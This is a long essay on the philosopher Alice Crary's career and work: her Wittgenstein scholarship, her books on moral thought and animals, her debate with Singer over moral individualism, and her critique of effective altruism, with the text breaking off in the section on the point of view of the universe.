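# Alice Crary: career, books, and the path to criticising effective altruism and longtermism

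## Education, posts and work on Wittgenstein

Alice Crary is an American moral philosopher who has spent most of her career at the New School for Social Research, the graduate faculty for social science and philosophy at The New School, a private university in New York. Her three main books, *Beyond Moral Judgment* (2007), *Inside Ethics* (2016) and, with Lori Gruen, *Animal Crisis* (2022), deal with moral thought and with how people think about animals and disability. Readers outside philosophy mostly know her as a critic of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. EA owes much to consequentialism, the view that an act is right if it brings about the best outcome. Since 2023 Crary has also written against longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future is a key moral priority,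 perhaps the highest.

Crary published her first article against effective altruism in 2021, after two decades of work on ethics, language and the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951). Much of what she later says about charity and AI depends on positions she took in that earlier work.

### Harvard and Pittsburgh

Crary grew up near Seattle and received an AB in philosophy from Harvard in June 1990. According to the June 2026 CV on her website, her honors thesis, "'I Know I'm in Pain': An Essay on the Philosophy of Wittgenstein", won Harvard's prize for the best student essay in philosophy. The title echoes a passage in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein found the sentence "I know I am in pain" odd because we talk of knowing where it makes sense to doubt, check and find out, and nobody checks whether she herself is in pain. If that is right,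 "I'm in pain" does not report on a private object whose existence other people can only guess at. In *Metaphysics and Morals*, a 2022 essay for the *Boston Review*, Crary makes a related point about behavior. She writes that Wittgenstein takes expressive behavior to be "drenched with psychological meaning", though he also thinks it can be hard to bring properly into view, so an observer may fail to see the pain in a wince.

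Hilary Putnam, who directed the thesis, had made his name with arguments about mind and meaning, including the claim that what a word refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings as well as what is in the speaker's head. By the 1980s he was also arguing that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values, an idea Crary has held throughout her career. In later work his standard example was the word "cruel". Calling a teacher cruel both describes and condemns them, and Putnam saw no way to remove the condemnation and keep a neutral description that covers the same cases.

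After a year teaching school in Quito, Ecuador, Crary began graduate work, divided between Pittsburgh and Harvard. For most of her Pittsburgh years she also worked as a counselor in a shelter for victims of domestic violence. In 1993–94 she was a research assistant at Harvard to Stanley Cavell, the leading American figure in ordinary language philosophy, a tradition that approaches philosophical problems by asking what we say and when we say it. As Cavell read him, Wittgenstein noticed how little fixes the way we use words. Having learned to say "feed the cat", we understand "feed the meter" without a rule for the new use. Cavell thought we can do this because we share a sense of what resembles what, what matters and what is funny, and that there was nothing deeper to appeal to. Crary took from him the idea that competent speakers keep extending their concepts, and that whether an extension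 is a good one is a matter for judgment.

Crary completed her doctorate at Pittsburgh in December 1999 under John McDowell, a prominent opponent of non-cognitivism. Non-cognitivist theories hold that moral words express attitudes and do not describe anything. In a 2022 essay, Crary traces these theories back to A. J. Ayer and Richard Hare. Ayer argued in 1936 that moral terms merely vent emotion, a view its detractors call the "boo-hurrah" theory. Hare added that a moral judgment commits the speaker to prescribing the same action in every relevantly similar case.

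McDowell's argument against non-cognitivists draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of following rules. If "courageous" had a neutral descriptive core with approval added on top, someone who felt none of the approval could learn the core alone and predict which new acts the rest of us would call courageous. McDowell doubted that this is generally possible, because the acts may have nothing in common that a person who does not care about courage could notice. One may have to share that concern, or at least imagine sharing it, to see which acts the word applies to. A non-cognitivist can reply that this shows only that our attitudes are complicated, so the acts they are directed at look unrelated to an outsider. The argument does not settle the question alone, but it allows for the idea that feeling can help a person see what is there. Crary's dissertation was titled "The Role of Feeling in Moral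 Thought".

### Posts, and the cuts at the New School

The New School hired Crary in 2000, a few months after her doctorate, and she rose from assistant to full professor. From 2014 to 2017 she chaired the philosophy department and co-directed a new graduate program in gender and sexuality studies. She spent 2017–18 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and 2018–19 as professor of philosophy and tutorial fellow at Regent's Park College, Oxford. In 2019 she returned to the New School as University Distinguished Professor. She was a visiting fellow at All Souls College, Oxford, in 2021–22, and has held the Walter A. Eberstadt chair since 2025. She spent 2025–26 in Paris, affiliated with the Maison Suger, the Sorbonne and the American University of Paris.

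Crary's many shorter visits included a fellowship in Frankfurt in 2009–10. She later tried to combine Wittgenstein's philosophy with the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, the German tradition that studies how societies hide their injustices from themselves. In 2018 she held a guest professorship in Innsbruck named after Wittgenstein.

In spring 2026 Crary gave an inaugural lecture on longtermism, which Public Seminar published as *Philosophy in the Time of Techno-Fascism*. She opened by saying that the university had warned staff and faculty, at her own school and others, that many firings were coming. Within weeks the university laid off 19 full-time faculty and 68 staff, according to Farfan (2026) in *New School Lays Off Nearly 90 People, Dealing Blow to Humanities*. All 19 taught at the New School for Social Research or at Eugene Lang College, the undergraduate liberal arts school.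 The university had already offered buyouts or early retirement to nearly 40% of its full-time faculty. Its president, Joel Towers, cited a 20% fall in enrollment since 2021 and a cumulative structural deficit of $160 million, and said the cuts would balance the budget in 2028. The head of the American Association of University Professors blamed bad management, property deals and executive pay.

Crary sided with the professors' association. In *If It Can Happen at The New School* (Crary, 2026), she treats the restructuring as an attack on the academic freedom that the university's founders set out to protect in 1919. By her count, ten of the 19 had tenure and an eleventh had just passed a tenure review. She adds that administrators paused doctoral admissions in the humanities while turning down at least $14 million offered to endow the places. She is an interested party, and she infers from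 where the president and provost spent money that they meant the liberal arts side to collapse. The tenure figures are stronger evidence for her case, since tenure exists to prevent this kind of dismissal.

The cuts have not ended. On November 18, 2026, senior administrators gave the trustees three restructuring models. Two of them would stop admissions to both Lang and the New School for Social Research and eventually close them, according to LaChance's *New School in NYC Considers Closing Two Colleges Amid Deficit* (2026), which draws on the student newspaper by way of the site Campus Reform. The trustees were to vote on December 2 but postponed the vote to January after a leak set off protests, the World Socialist Web Site reported in *The New School trustees to vote on closing liberal arts* (2026). Both outlets are partisan, on opposite sides, and they give the same date. LaChance gives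 a projected deficit of $17.5 million, while La Vie Zine's *The New School may close two colleges amid financial crisis* (2026), a *New York Post* story, cites unnamed insiders who put it above $40 million. Crary still has her post, and The New School's faculty page, *Alice Crary*, lists two courses on animals and ethics for spring 2027.

In her essay on the cuts, Crary also follows John Dewey, the American philosopher who taught at the early New School, in arguing that thinking can always turn up new standards for judging whether a problem has been solved. She concludes that no outside measure, such as profit or student placement, can settle in advance whether a university is doing well. She had made a similar argument about language in 2000, in the first book she edited.

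### *The New Wittgenstein* and the resolute reading

Crary co-edited *The New Wittgenstein* (Crary and Read, 2000) while finishing her doctorate, and wrote its introduction. The book has two parts, one on Wittgenstein's later writings and one on the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), the only philosophical book he published in his lifetime. All three of Crary's teachers contributed essays. The collection made widely known what philosophers now call the resolute reading, on which Wittgenstein offers no theory of language but tries to free readers from wanting one.

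The reading starts from a puzzle about what readers can learn from the *Tractatus*. For some seventy pages, Wittgenstein appears to explain how sentences picture facts and what logic is. At the end, he writes that anyone who understands him will recognize his sentences as nonsensical, and must throw away the ladder after climbing it. On the traditional interpretation, these sentences are illuminating nonsense, because they fail to state inexpressible truths about how language relates to the world but still let us glimpse them.

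Cora Diamond and James Conant, the two philosophers most responsible for the resolute reading, regard it as a failure of nerve to throw away the ladder but keep the unsayable truths. They argue that "Caesar is a prime number" is nonsense because nobody has given "is a prime number" a meaning for use after a person's name, not because the meanings of its parts clash. Somebody could give it one, perhaps as slang for a loner, and then the sentence would be true or false like any other. Until then it is as empty as "piggly wiggle", and there is no impossible thought that it tries to express. On this account, the *Tractatus* works by drawing readers into sentences that feel like a theory and letting them discover, one sentence at a time, that they had meant nothing definite by them.

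Crary's introduction extended the idea to Wittgenstein's later philosophy. Interpreters had usually attributed two theories to him, an early one on which language pictures the world and a later one on which the meaning of a word is its use. Crary thought both readings credited him with the fantasy he was trying to cure people of, that we can stand outside language and survey how words connect to things.

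The best reply came from Peter Hacker, an Oxford scholar of Wittgenstein whose dissenting essay Crary and Read printed at the end of the volume. Hacker argued first that resolute readers are not entitled to their account of nonsense, because they take it from remarks in the body of the *Tractatus*, which on their own reading we are supposed to throw away. His second argument is historical. In August 1919 Wittgenstein wrote to Bertrand Russell that the main point of the book was the distinction between what propositions can say and what can only be shown, and called it "the cardinal problem of philosophy". In later years he criticized the *Tractatus* for mistaken doctrines, which suggests he thought it contained doctrines.

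Conant and Diamond have since answered that a writer can set out to have no doctrines and still hold some without noticing, and that the later Wittgenstein was attacking these unnoticed doctrines. This accounts fairly well for the later criticisms, but less well for the letter to Russell, where Wittgenstein describes what he thought he had achieved. The resolute reading remains the harder one to defend as a claim about what he intended in 1919, even if one finds its account of nonsense convincing.

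### Is meaning as use conservative?

Crary's own chapter, "Wittgenstein's philosophy in relation to political thought", concerns the later writings, so the letter to Russell does not apply to it. She challenges the old complaint that Wittgenstein's philosophy favors the established order. Critics such as Ernest Gellner, and some admirers, such as the Hungarian philosopher J. C. Nyíri, drew this conclusion from his remarks that for a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and that philosophy "leaves everything as it is".

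The reasoning is roughly that if a community never calls the beating of servants cruel, and its practice fixes what "cruel" means there, then a servant who protests that the beatings are cruel has either misused the word or given it a new meaning. Either way, she has not shown that the others are wrong. Crary calls interpretations with this result "inviolability" interpretations, because they place a community's practices beyond rational criticism. She points out that conservatives are not the only ones who hold them. Readers who find a tolerant relativism in Wittgenstein often rely on the same premise but draw a different moral from it.

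She objects to the premise that an observer could record "the practice" without making any judgments about meaning, and then read the meaning off the record. This is the outside standpoint again, with usage taking the place of the objects in older theories. But a list of past uses does not determine how to apply a word to new cases, as the parking meter example suggests. To tell whether the servant is stretching the word or applying it properly for the first time, we have to think about what cruelty is and why it matters, and look at what is happening to her. The servant may be right, and the rest of her community may have failed to see what they commit themselves to by using the word. The nature of language neither guarantees that a critic will win such an argument nor rules it out.

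This argument refutes the inference from "meaning is use" to "established usage cannot be wrong", which was the main philosophical support for the charge. It does not answer Nyíri's other evidence, which concerns Wittgenstein's temperament and his sympathy for conservative writers such as Oswald Spengler. A follower of Hacker could also still object. Hacker holds that words have rules of use which philosophers can set out, and that breaking them produces nonsense. If so, a critic can extend a word's use only so far before losing its meaning. Crary would presumably reply that we find that limit case by case. That seems right for words like "cruel", which are the kind political argument mostly depends on, and less obviously right for words with tight definitions.

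### Cavell, Diamond and *The Political Wittgenstein*

Crary edited *Reading Cavell* (2006) with Sanford Shieh and contributed an essay on J. L. Austin and the ethics of speech. She then edited *Wittgenstein and the Moral Life* (2007), a volume in honor of Diamond. Her essay in that volume, "Humans, Animals, Right and Wrong", is an early sign of her turn toward writing about animals, which she completed in her later books.

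Crary is one of the advisers to the literary estate of Cavell, whom she learned from and who died in 2018. She, Nancy Bauer and Sandra Laugier edited *Here and There* (2022), the first volume drawn from the writings he left, and they are preparing a book of interviews with him for 2027. Crary and Conant are to be the literary executors of Diamond, whom Crary also learned from.

Her most recent work on Wittgenstein returns to the question of the 2000 chapter. *The Political Wittgenstein* (de Lara and Crary, 2026), a 75-page book in a Cambridge University Press series, tells four stories about how readers came to find a conservative, relativist, liberal or Marxist politics in his philosophy. Crary's CV gave its publication date as July 6, 2026, while advance listings at two booksellers gave July 31 and August 31, and none of the three confirms that it is out. The advance description includes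 the question of whether the later philosophy could supply "a radical methodology" for resisting "modernity's logic" and reimagining democratic life. That goes well beyond the 2000 chapter, which defended Wittgenstein against the charge of conservatism but did not claim him for the opposing side.

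## Beyond Moral Judgment, Inside Ethics and Animal Crisis

Crary's three main books develop the idea behind her earlier argument about the word "cruel", that someone who tries to observe without caring about anything may miss what is going on. In *Beyond Moral Judgment* (2007), she applies it to everyday speech and novels. *Inside Ethics* (2016) is about the minds of people and animals. In *Animal Crisis* (2022), she and the philosopher Lori Gruen examine the institutions that harm both people and animals.

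### *Beyond Moral Judgment*

In *Beyond Moral Judgment*, Crary argues against the idea that ethics is one subject among others, which we enter only when we call something good, wrong or unjust. She quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle on *Pride and Prejudice*. Ryle says Elizabeth Bennet has a "dangerous cocksureness" about other people and a proper sense of her own worth, while her sister Jane is too diffident even to notice when others take advantage of her. He uses hardly any words that philosophers would class as moral, but a reader who follows him learns something about how self-respect differs from conceit, and may treat people differently afterwards.

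Crary thinks this is possible because of how we learn to talk. A child has no rule for extending a word to new cases, as in Cavell's example of the parking meter, so she has to learn which similarities matter. By the time she can speak, she has a sense of what is important, and Crary holds that this sense is inseparable from a view of what matters most in life. A person may therefore draw on her moral outlook when she describes two sisters or a dinner party, whatever words she uses. Duncan Richter, who reviewed *Beyond Moral Judgment* for Metapsychology, writes that Crary sees ethics as a dimension of all discourse rather than an area of it.

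Cavell, Diamond and the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch had said similar things. Crary's contribution was to challenge the assumptions that make the idea look strange. One is that every sentence has a literal meaning that determines when it is true, regardless of who says it or why. She challenges this with an example from J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher of ordinary language, who asked whether "France is hexagonal" is true and answered that it may be good enough for a general but not for a geographer. To judge the sentence, we have to know what the speaker is trying to do with it.

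The other assumption concerns objectivity. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral values would have to be "queer" things, since they would be part of the world and yet give anyone who noticed them a reason to act. Crary replies that they look queer only on a narrow conception of objectivity, on which we get closer to how things are by stripping away our feelings and point of view. On her wider conception, something is objective if a person who doesn't register it is missing something, even if registering it takes certain feelings. She still excludes merely subjective qualities, which the reviewer of *Inside Ethics* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains as those a thing has only when it actually produces a response in someone. The qualities she includes depend on the response the thing would produce in the right conditions. For example, a tune is annoying only when it annoys someone,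 but a ripe tomato is red even in the dark because of how it would look to us in daylight.

Crary defends the wider conception with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil writes out the even numbers up to 1,000. As John Hacker-Wright explains in a review of *Inside Ethics* for the journal *Hypatia*, everything the pupil has written so far is consistent with continuing to either 1,002 or 1,004. On Crary's reading, we can say why 1,002 is correct only by relying on abilities and reactions that we picked up in learning to count. If arithmetic depends on such responses and is still objective, then ethics can depend on them and be objective too. This removes one obstacle, but it does not show that moral judgments are as secure as sums, because almost everyone who learns to count writes 1,002, while people with the same upbringing disagree about eating meat.

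If feeling can help us see what is there, then a novelist who changes how we feel may be giving us reasons, not just influencing us. Crary reads Austen, Tolstoy and E. M. Forster this way. She makes a parallel claim about feminist work on domestic violence and sexual harassment. Remarks, jokes and touches in an office may look unrelated when listed neutrally, but someone who appreciates what it is like to depend for a living on the man responsible can see what they have in common.

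Simon Kirchin, who reviewed *Beyond Moral Judgment* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks Crary's conclusion is right but finds gaps in her argument. He argues that we could accept wider objectivity and still hold that only a limited set of distinctly moral feelings guides our moral concepts. He also objects that Crary never says what makes a concept moral. If diffidence is a moral concept, then Ryle was making moral judgments, and his remarks are not an example of moral thought beyond them. If it isn't, Crary needs a line between moral and other concepts that her own discussions keep blurring. Kirchin also suspects that she has invented a "bogey man", since many philosophers already write about character and emotion.

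Crary came close to replying in correspondence with Christopher Grau, who wrote a *Critical Study of Beyond Moral Judgment*. Grau suggested that we acquire an evaluative outlook with language, and that this outlook includes our taste in art as well as our morals. Crary accepted the word "evaluative", provided we remember that any bit of language, whatever it is about, may contribute directly to moral thinking. Kirchin's question about diffidence doesn't undermine this claim, because the claim doesn't need a sharp line between moral and other concepts. It is also less controversial, which makes it harder to say who its opponents are.

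Disagreement is a bigger problem for the book. Grau points out that if each of us deepens her concepts through her own reading and experience, we may grow further apart. He contrasts this with Jonathan Lear's account of Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, whose people could no longer practice courage as they had understood it. Lear thinks Plenty Coups helped them by making the idea thinner, so it no longer depended on a way of life they had lost. Crary's novelists mostly add detail, and she says little about how people could settle a dispute once their outlooks have diverged.

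### *Inside Ethics*

In *Inside Ethics*, Crary argues that we need an engaged point of view to see what people and animals think and feel. She considers researchers who code dogs' behavior for jealousy. A researcher who ticked "jealous" for a dog excitedly taking a treat from its owner would not understand what jealousy is in a dog's life. To do better, the researcher would need some idea of what matters to dogs.

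Crary generalizes from such cases. We recognize states of mind in behavior, and we have to see the point of behavior to understand it, which takes a sense of what is important in the life of that kind of creature. She regards this sense as already ethical. If descriptions that rely on it can be objective in the wider sense, then humans and animals have moral characteristics that an attentive person can observe. This is what she means by calling them "inside ethics".

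Crary rejects a division of labor in which scientists supply neutral facts about animals and philosophers then apply moral principles to them. An essay in The Point explains why that arrangement might trouble people who campaign for animals. They want to say that tying up a hedgehog to use as a croquet ball, as in *Alice in Wonderland*, is an abuse in itself, whether or not it upsets any human. That claim is hard to reconcile with the view that nature has only the value we project onto it.

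The step from what matters to a creature to ethics is the most doubtful. In a 2018 symposium on the book at the online forum Syndicate, Anne-Marie Søndergaard Christensen observed that we can see the point of seasoning food or choosing flattering glasses without any ethical view of human life. Hacker-Wright makes a stronger objection, that someone may understand perfectly well that a social animal suffers when it is alone and still not care. A skilled torturer presumably knows a good deal about what matters to his victims.

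Crary's text suggests a partial answer. She writes that to recognize a creature's state of mind, we must have "at least imaginatively" adopted an attitude toward it as a being that merits concern. The torturer could do this in imagination and still withhold concern. That would explain how he understands so much, but it would also mean that someone can understand a victim's state of mind without responding morally. If he then denied that the victim merits any concern, Crary would need some further reason to say that he is missing a fact.

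Avner Baz, another contributor to the symposium, doubts that talk of objectivity helps. "How do you know?" is a normal reply to a claim about the weather, but an odd one to "Don't be cruel to animals." Baz would prefer Crary to invite readers to see animals differently, and to admit that she depends on their willingness to try. Crary answered, with some irritation, that she had written exactly that kind of book, and that by "objective" she had meant only that people who fail to register something are missing something. That still claims more than an invitation does, because it implies that a reader who declines has made a mistake.

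### Moral individualism and the exchange with Singer

*Inside Ethics* also contains Crary's main case against moral individualism, the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics, which may include its relationships to others, and never on its species alone. Its best-known defender is the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In *All Animals Are Equal*, the first chapter of *Animal Liberation*, he starts from equality between people. People are not equally clever or strong, so Singer bases their equality on the principle that we should give equal weight to everyone's interests, which does not mean treating everyone the same way. Racists violate this principle, and so do people who discount a pig's pain because it is a pig's, which Singer calls speciesism.

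People who rank humans higher usually reply that humans can reason, talk and plan. But some humans with severe cognitive disabilities can do these things no better than many animals. Anyone who bases moral status on these capacities must therefore lower the status of some humans, raise that of some animals, or both. In *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009), Singer proposes replacing the belief that all human lives have equal value with a graduated view that covers both humans and animals.

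This argument is powerful because it can persuade even someone who feels no sympathy for pigs. That matters because people have often lacked sympathy for those of other races or religions. The argument also gives a plausible answer in imaginary cases. If we met intelligent beings from another planet, few of us would think they mattered less because they weren't human.

Crary asks why moral standing should need grounds of this sort. She thinks simply being human, or being a dog, is morally important, and that what matters in a typical human life guides us in how to treat every human, including those who lack the usual abilities. Her main example for disability is Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, whose narrator, Charlie, has an intellectual disability until surgery briefly makes him brilliant. He then realizes that the workmates he took for friends had been laughing at him. Readers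 come to see that the workmates were humiliating him even when he could not tell. For animals, Crary describes workers at a California factory farm who pushed sick cattle around with a forklift, and argues that their callousness went beyond the pain they caused.

An individualist can explain part of this. Charlie wanted friends and did not have them, which was bad for him whether or not he knew it. This explanation works less well for someone who could never have wanted friends. In that case, Crary relies on our sense that mocking the person would still be an affront.

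Crary thinks we can trust that a story like Keyes's has shown us something, and not merely played on our feelings, when its perspective helps us make sense of practices that would otherwise puzzle us. In J. M. Coetzee's *Disgrace*, a man handles the corpses of dogs with care, and she thinks his outlook helps us understand why people treat dead bodies with respect. The Notre Dame reviewer of *Inside Ethics* objects that rival stories could each make sense of the practices they favor. Hacker-Wright takes another of Crary's examples, a memoir about nursing a dying, partly demented dog, and imagines a reader who thinks such care is a waste of money and sees the memoir as a sentimental excuse for a practice better given up. Crary's test helps people understand a practice they already value, but it gives skeptics little reason to value it.

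The dispute with Singer became personal through the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has very significant cognitive disabilities and cannot speak. In a public debate in 2008, Singer pressed Kittay to say which capacities gave Sesha equal moral importance. Kittay thought this meant looking "in the wrong place". On November 28, 2017, Crary joined them at Princeton to debate whether comparisons between cognitively disabled people and animals have a role in ethics. The next year, she published an essay on the history of these comparisons. In 2019 the *Zeitschrift für Ethik und Moralphilosophie*, a German ethics journal, printed responses by Singer and Kittay with Crary's reply.

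Crary traces the history of comparing people to animals from Darwin's *Descent of Man*, where he placed "idiots" and some races closer to animals than other humans are, to the propaganda the Nazis used to justify murdering 200,000 psychiatric patients. Singer usually answers that he has no such politics and thinks highly of animals. For Kittay, "it makes little difference that the speaker evinces a great fondness for pigs." Crary agreed, though she allowed for writers such as Sunaura Taylor, a disability scholar who has tried to reclaim the animal comparisons that people used to insult her as a child.

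The history is a good reason to be careful, but it cannot show that Singer's argument is unsound. To show that, Crary relies on her account of objectivity. She argues that Singer treats being human as morally irrelevant because he assumes that we see the world accurately only by setting our attitudes aside. Without that assumption, it is unclear why we should look for grounds beyond being human. In his 2019 response, Singer restated his position and pointed to the suffering that humans inflict on a trillion or more vertebrates each year. He granted that his views "may operate to the disadvantage of cognitively disabled humans". Crary wrote that he had "simply ducked" the challenge.

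He had, but he has a reply. Someone can agree that values are part of the world, and that seeing them takes the right sensitivities, and still doubt that species membership matters. Giving up the neutral standpoint leaves that question open, so Crary has to persuade us with cases like Charlie's. Readers who see those cases differently can hold on to individualism without being confused about objectivity.

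Crary also claims to offer animals more than Singer does. She says he still ranks humans first because typical humans have most of the capacities he counts, whereas on her view animals matter in a "non-inferior" way. She is less clear about conflicts, such as whether we may experiment on rats to treat sick children. Singer's graduated view at least gives us a way to approach that question, even if many people dislike its conclusions in other cases.

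### *Animal Crisis*

In *Inside Ethics*, the main obstacles to seeing animals clearly are philosophical. In the Syndicate symposium, Nora Hämäläinen had worried that Crary's concern with objective judgment could lead her to ignore the economic and cultural setting of moral life. By 2019 Crary was writing that people may need social movements and works of art to help them notice what once seemed unimportant. *Animal Crisis* goes further in this direction. Its subtitle, *A New Critical Theory*, refers to the Frankfurt School, whose members wanted their studies of hidden injustice to help people change society. Crary and Gruen want to do the same for our treatment of animals. They criticize the practices that harm animals. *New Way Out?*, a 2023 review in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics*, notes that they also criticize philosophers such as Singer who have tried to defend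 animals.

Each of the seven chapters takes up one kind of animal, beginning with orangutans. Companies clear and burn rainforest in Borneo and Sumatra to grow oil palms, and the apes lose their food and shelter. Rescue centers take in orphans but struggle to find forest to release them into. A moral individualist can explain why it is wrong to harm each orangutan, and might recommend donating to a rescue center or avoiding palm oil. Crary and Gruen ask why the clearing continues when hardly anybody wishes orangutans ill, and answer that companies can profit by treating a forest and everything living in it as free material. The same companies take land from Indigenous communities, and smoke from the fires makes people ill.

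Crary and Gruen therefore think that harms to animals and to people often have the same causes, some economic and some in how people think. Drawing on ecofeminists, who study how the domination of women and of nature are connected, they argue that capitalism depends on things it does not pay for, including women's care work, colonized land and the lives of animals. They also think that once a society accepts a ranking with humans at the top, it can excuse mistreating some humans by placing them lower, as Crary had argued about disability.

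Countries that were not capitalist are a problem for the economic claim. In the decades after the Second World War, Soviet fleets killed roughly 180,000 whales that they never reported, largely to meet state production targets. Crary and Gruen could argue, as the Frankfurt School philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno did, that the urge to dominate nature is much older than capitalism. That would explain the whaling, but it would also make it less likely that replacing capitalism would save the orangutans. Defenders of piecemeal reform can add that the European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012 without changing its economic system. Hens in larger cages are probably better off, though they are still part of the industry that Crary and Gruen oppose.

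Crary is also writing a book called *All Justice is Animal Justice*. In her June 2026 CV, she expected to finish the manuscript that summer and named no publisher. Taken literally, the title makes a stronger claim than *Animal Crisis* does. But slaughterhouse workers who win safer conditions and better pay have gained some justice, even if the plant kills as many animals as before.

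## How Crary came to criticise effective altruism

Crary's case against effective altruism began with animal advocates she met in February 2020 at a summit in Miami held by the Brooks Institute for Animal Law and Policy. They included sanctuary managers, vegan educators and directors of food access programs. Crary recalls in *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (2020) that some of them said they had lost significant funding because of giving guided by effective altruism, or that the threat of losing it had pushed them into programs that didn't fit their missions. Someone proposed a book, and someone else suggested writing the chapters as letters to an effective altruist.

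These accounts persuaded Crary that EA needed a thorough critique. She gives no names or sums, and her sources had money at stake. A group that lost its grant to a better group might make the same complaint. But few donors support work for farmed animals, so one or two large funders can reshape the field. Crary says many advocates keep quiet for fear of offending these funders.

Crary's own "letter" became a talk for Oxford Public Philosophy on June 11, 2020, in which she concluded that EA "might need to be given up". Her article *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, is harsher, adding a long section on capitalism and calling the movement a case of moral corruption. Oxford University Press published the book as *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), edited by Crary, Gruen and the feminist writer Carol J. Adams. Crary's chapter makes the same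 case as the article, and a coda discusses longtermism.

### The institutional critique

Economists and political theorists had already developed what Crary calls the institutional critique, which holds that effective altruism favors measurable, short-term help and neglects the social structures that cause suffering. Effective altruists have often compared health programs using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, and a year with a painful illness counts for less. Donors can use QALYs to compare sparing ten people AIDS with sparing a hundred people severe arthritis. Randomized trials can measure a program's effect by comparing people who received it with similar people who did not.

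These tools work better for a program that hands out bed nets than for a ten-year campaign to change a law. Critics say that EA therefore has a "measurability bias", and that its donors treat symptoms rather than causes.

Crary thinks effective altruists can accommodate most of this criticism. Consequentialists can judge anything that has consequences, including mass movements, so those who have neglected movements can start counting them without changing their principles. Peter Singer and the philosopher Jeff Sebo said much the same in a 2018 chapter on activism. By Crary's account, they admitted the bias and urged effective altruists to draw on history and social theory to judge what movements achieve. In 2020 Crary thought such replies succeeded. A year later she called them valid only "to some extent", because they rest on the assumption that we should judge attempts to change a society's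 norms by their causal effects.

EA could easily accept some of the criticism. One chapter of the 2023 volume, for example, argues that campaigns for cage-free eggs can backfire in India, where many hens still roam freely. Urban shoppers learn to prefer cage-free factory eggs to battery eggs, and overlook traditional eggs, which are far better than either. If that is right, such campaigns don't work in India, which gives effective altruists a reason to stop funding them there.

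Other defenders question whether individual donors should try to change institutions at all. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan writes that he is neither a community nor a state, and can decide only what he will do. He would like some people to relieve poverty directly while others work for political reform. He thinks condemning the first group is like condemning a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of working to end war. Knowledge at Wharton raises a similar question in introducing an interview with Brian Berkey, a philosopher who has argued that no plausible version of the institutional critique conflicts with EA's core commitments.

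The comparison counts against the view that only structural change is worth supporting. It does less to answer the complaint from Miami, where people working for structural change said that EA was drawing money away from them. McMahan also took seriously some economists' objections that aid groups can undermine governments that might do the job better, and that when these groups pay for clinics, a dictator can spend the money saved on soldiers.

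In *Against Effective Altruism*, a short Leiter Reports blog post on Crary's article, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter called the institutional critique "the really decisive one". Crary thinks it is the critique that least threatens EA's principles. Both could be right, because effective altruists may be able to fund movements without contradicting their principles and still hardly ever do it. People who depend on those movements will care more about the funding than about whether effective altruists are consistent.

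### Animal Charity Evaluators' 2019 ratings

Crary's main evidence about effective altruism in practice comes from Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA-aligned group that rates animal charities. She reports in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that nine organizations received one of its two highest ratings for 2019. At least eight focused on farmed animals. Crary classes six of those eight, including The Humane League and Compassion in World Farming, as mainly seeking to improve animal welfare within the industry. The other two, the Good Food Institute and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, aimed more at changing the system.

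The focus on farmed animals is easy to defend. According to the evaluator, people kill 3,400 farm animals for every dog or cat put down in a shelter, yet farm animals receive a small fraction of donations. Crary accepts this focus but objects to the six groups working for reform within the industry. The evaluator said it was more confident in its estimates of short-term welfare gains than in estimates of long-term change, which is close to what critics call measurability bias.

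But it may be reasonable to prefer the estimates one trusts more. To show bias, Crary would need to know which groups the evaluator turned down, and whether it ignored good evidence of their long-term success. The count also leaves out how much money each group received because of its rating. The evaluator has at times listed legal and legislative work among its high priorities, so the ratings may not reflect everything it values. The ratings are also seven years old, so they don't establish how it chooses charities today.

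The count also doesn't show that welfare reforms keep factory farming going. Crary says the reforms might do so by affirming the principles the industry runs on, but she also accepts that they can reduce the pain of many animals and may even hasten the industry's end.

### The point of view of the universe

Crary's philosophical critique targets the standpoint from which effective altruists compare one good with another. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called it the point of view of the universe, from which everyone's wellbeing counts equally. Singer's best-known argument shows its appeal. We would wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined our clothes. If a donation can save a child far away at a similar cost, Singer sees no reason why distance should matter.

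The usual objection to this standpoint comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. George can take a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. The outcome may be better if George accepts. Williams thought a theory that simply requires him to accept treats his deepest commitments as one more item in the calculation, and so attacks his integrity.

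Many effective altruists find this self-indulgent. McMahan adds that if a person's own projects can excuse them from saving a stranger, it is hard to see why those projects could not also excuse them for killing one.

Crary thinks this reply misses a better objection, that a detached observer may fail to see what matters. This objection doesn't depend on morality asking too much of us. In making it, Crary applies her wider conception of objectivity and draws on a group of women who did philosophy at Oxford during and after the Second World War, including Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot. In Murdoch's best-known example, a mother thinks her son has married a vulgar, noisy girl. She suspects herself of jealousy, looks again, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and fun. The girl has not changed, but the mother now sees her more justly, which she could not have done by caring less.

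Crary borrows Foot's argument about the phrase "the most good". Benevolence aims at other people's wellbeing, and a benevolent person can sensibly say that one result is better than another. But Foot insists that "we have found this end within morality", and that it is not an outside standard for judging everything we do. Justice, for example, aims at giving people what they are owed. Suppose a judge could calm a mob and save several lives by convicting a man she knows to be innocent. Crary would say that the result of refusing is not morally worse, whereas many of us would say that it is worse but that the judge must refuse anyway. The judge may wish that the mob's victims had lived, but that wish comes from benevolence, which doesn't determine what is best in this case. If we can't rank the results from a standpoint outside the virtues, then "the most good" has no clear sense.

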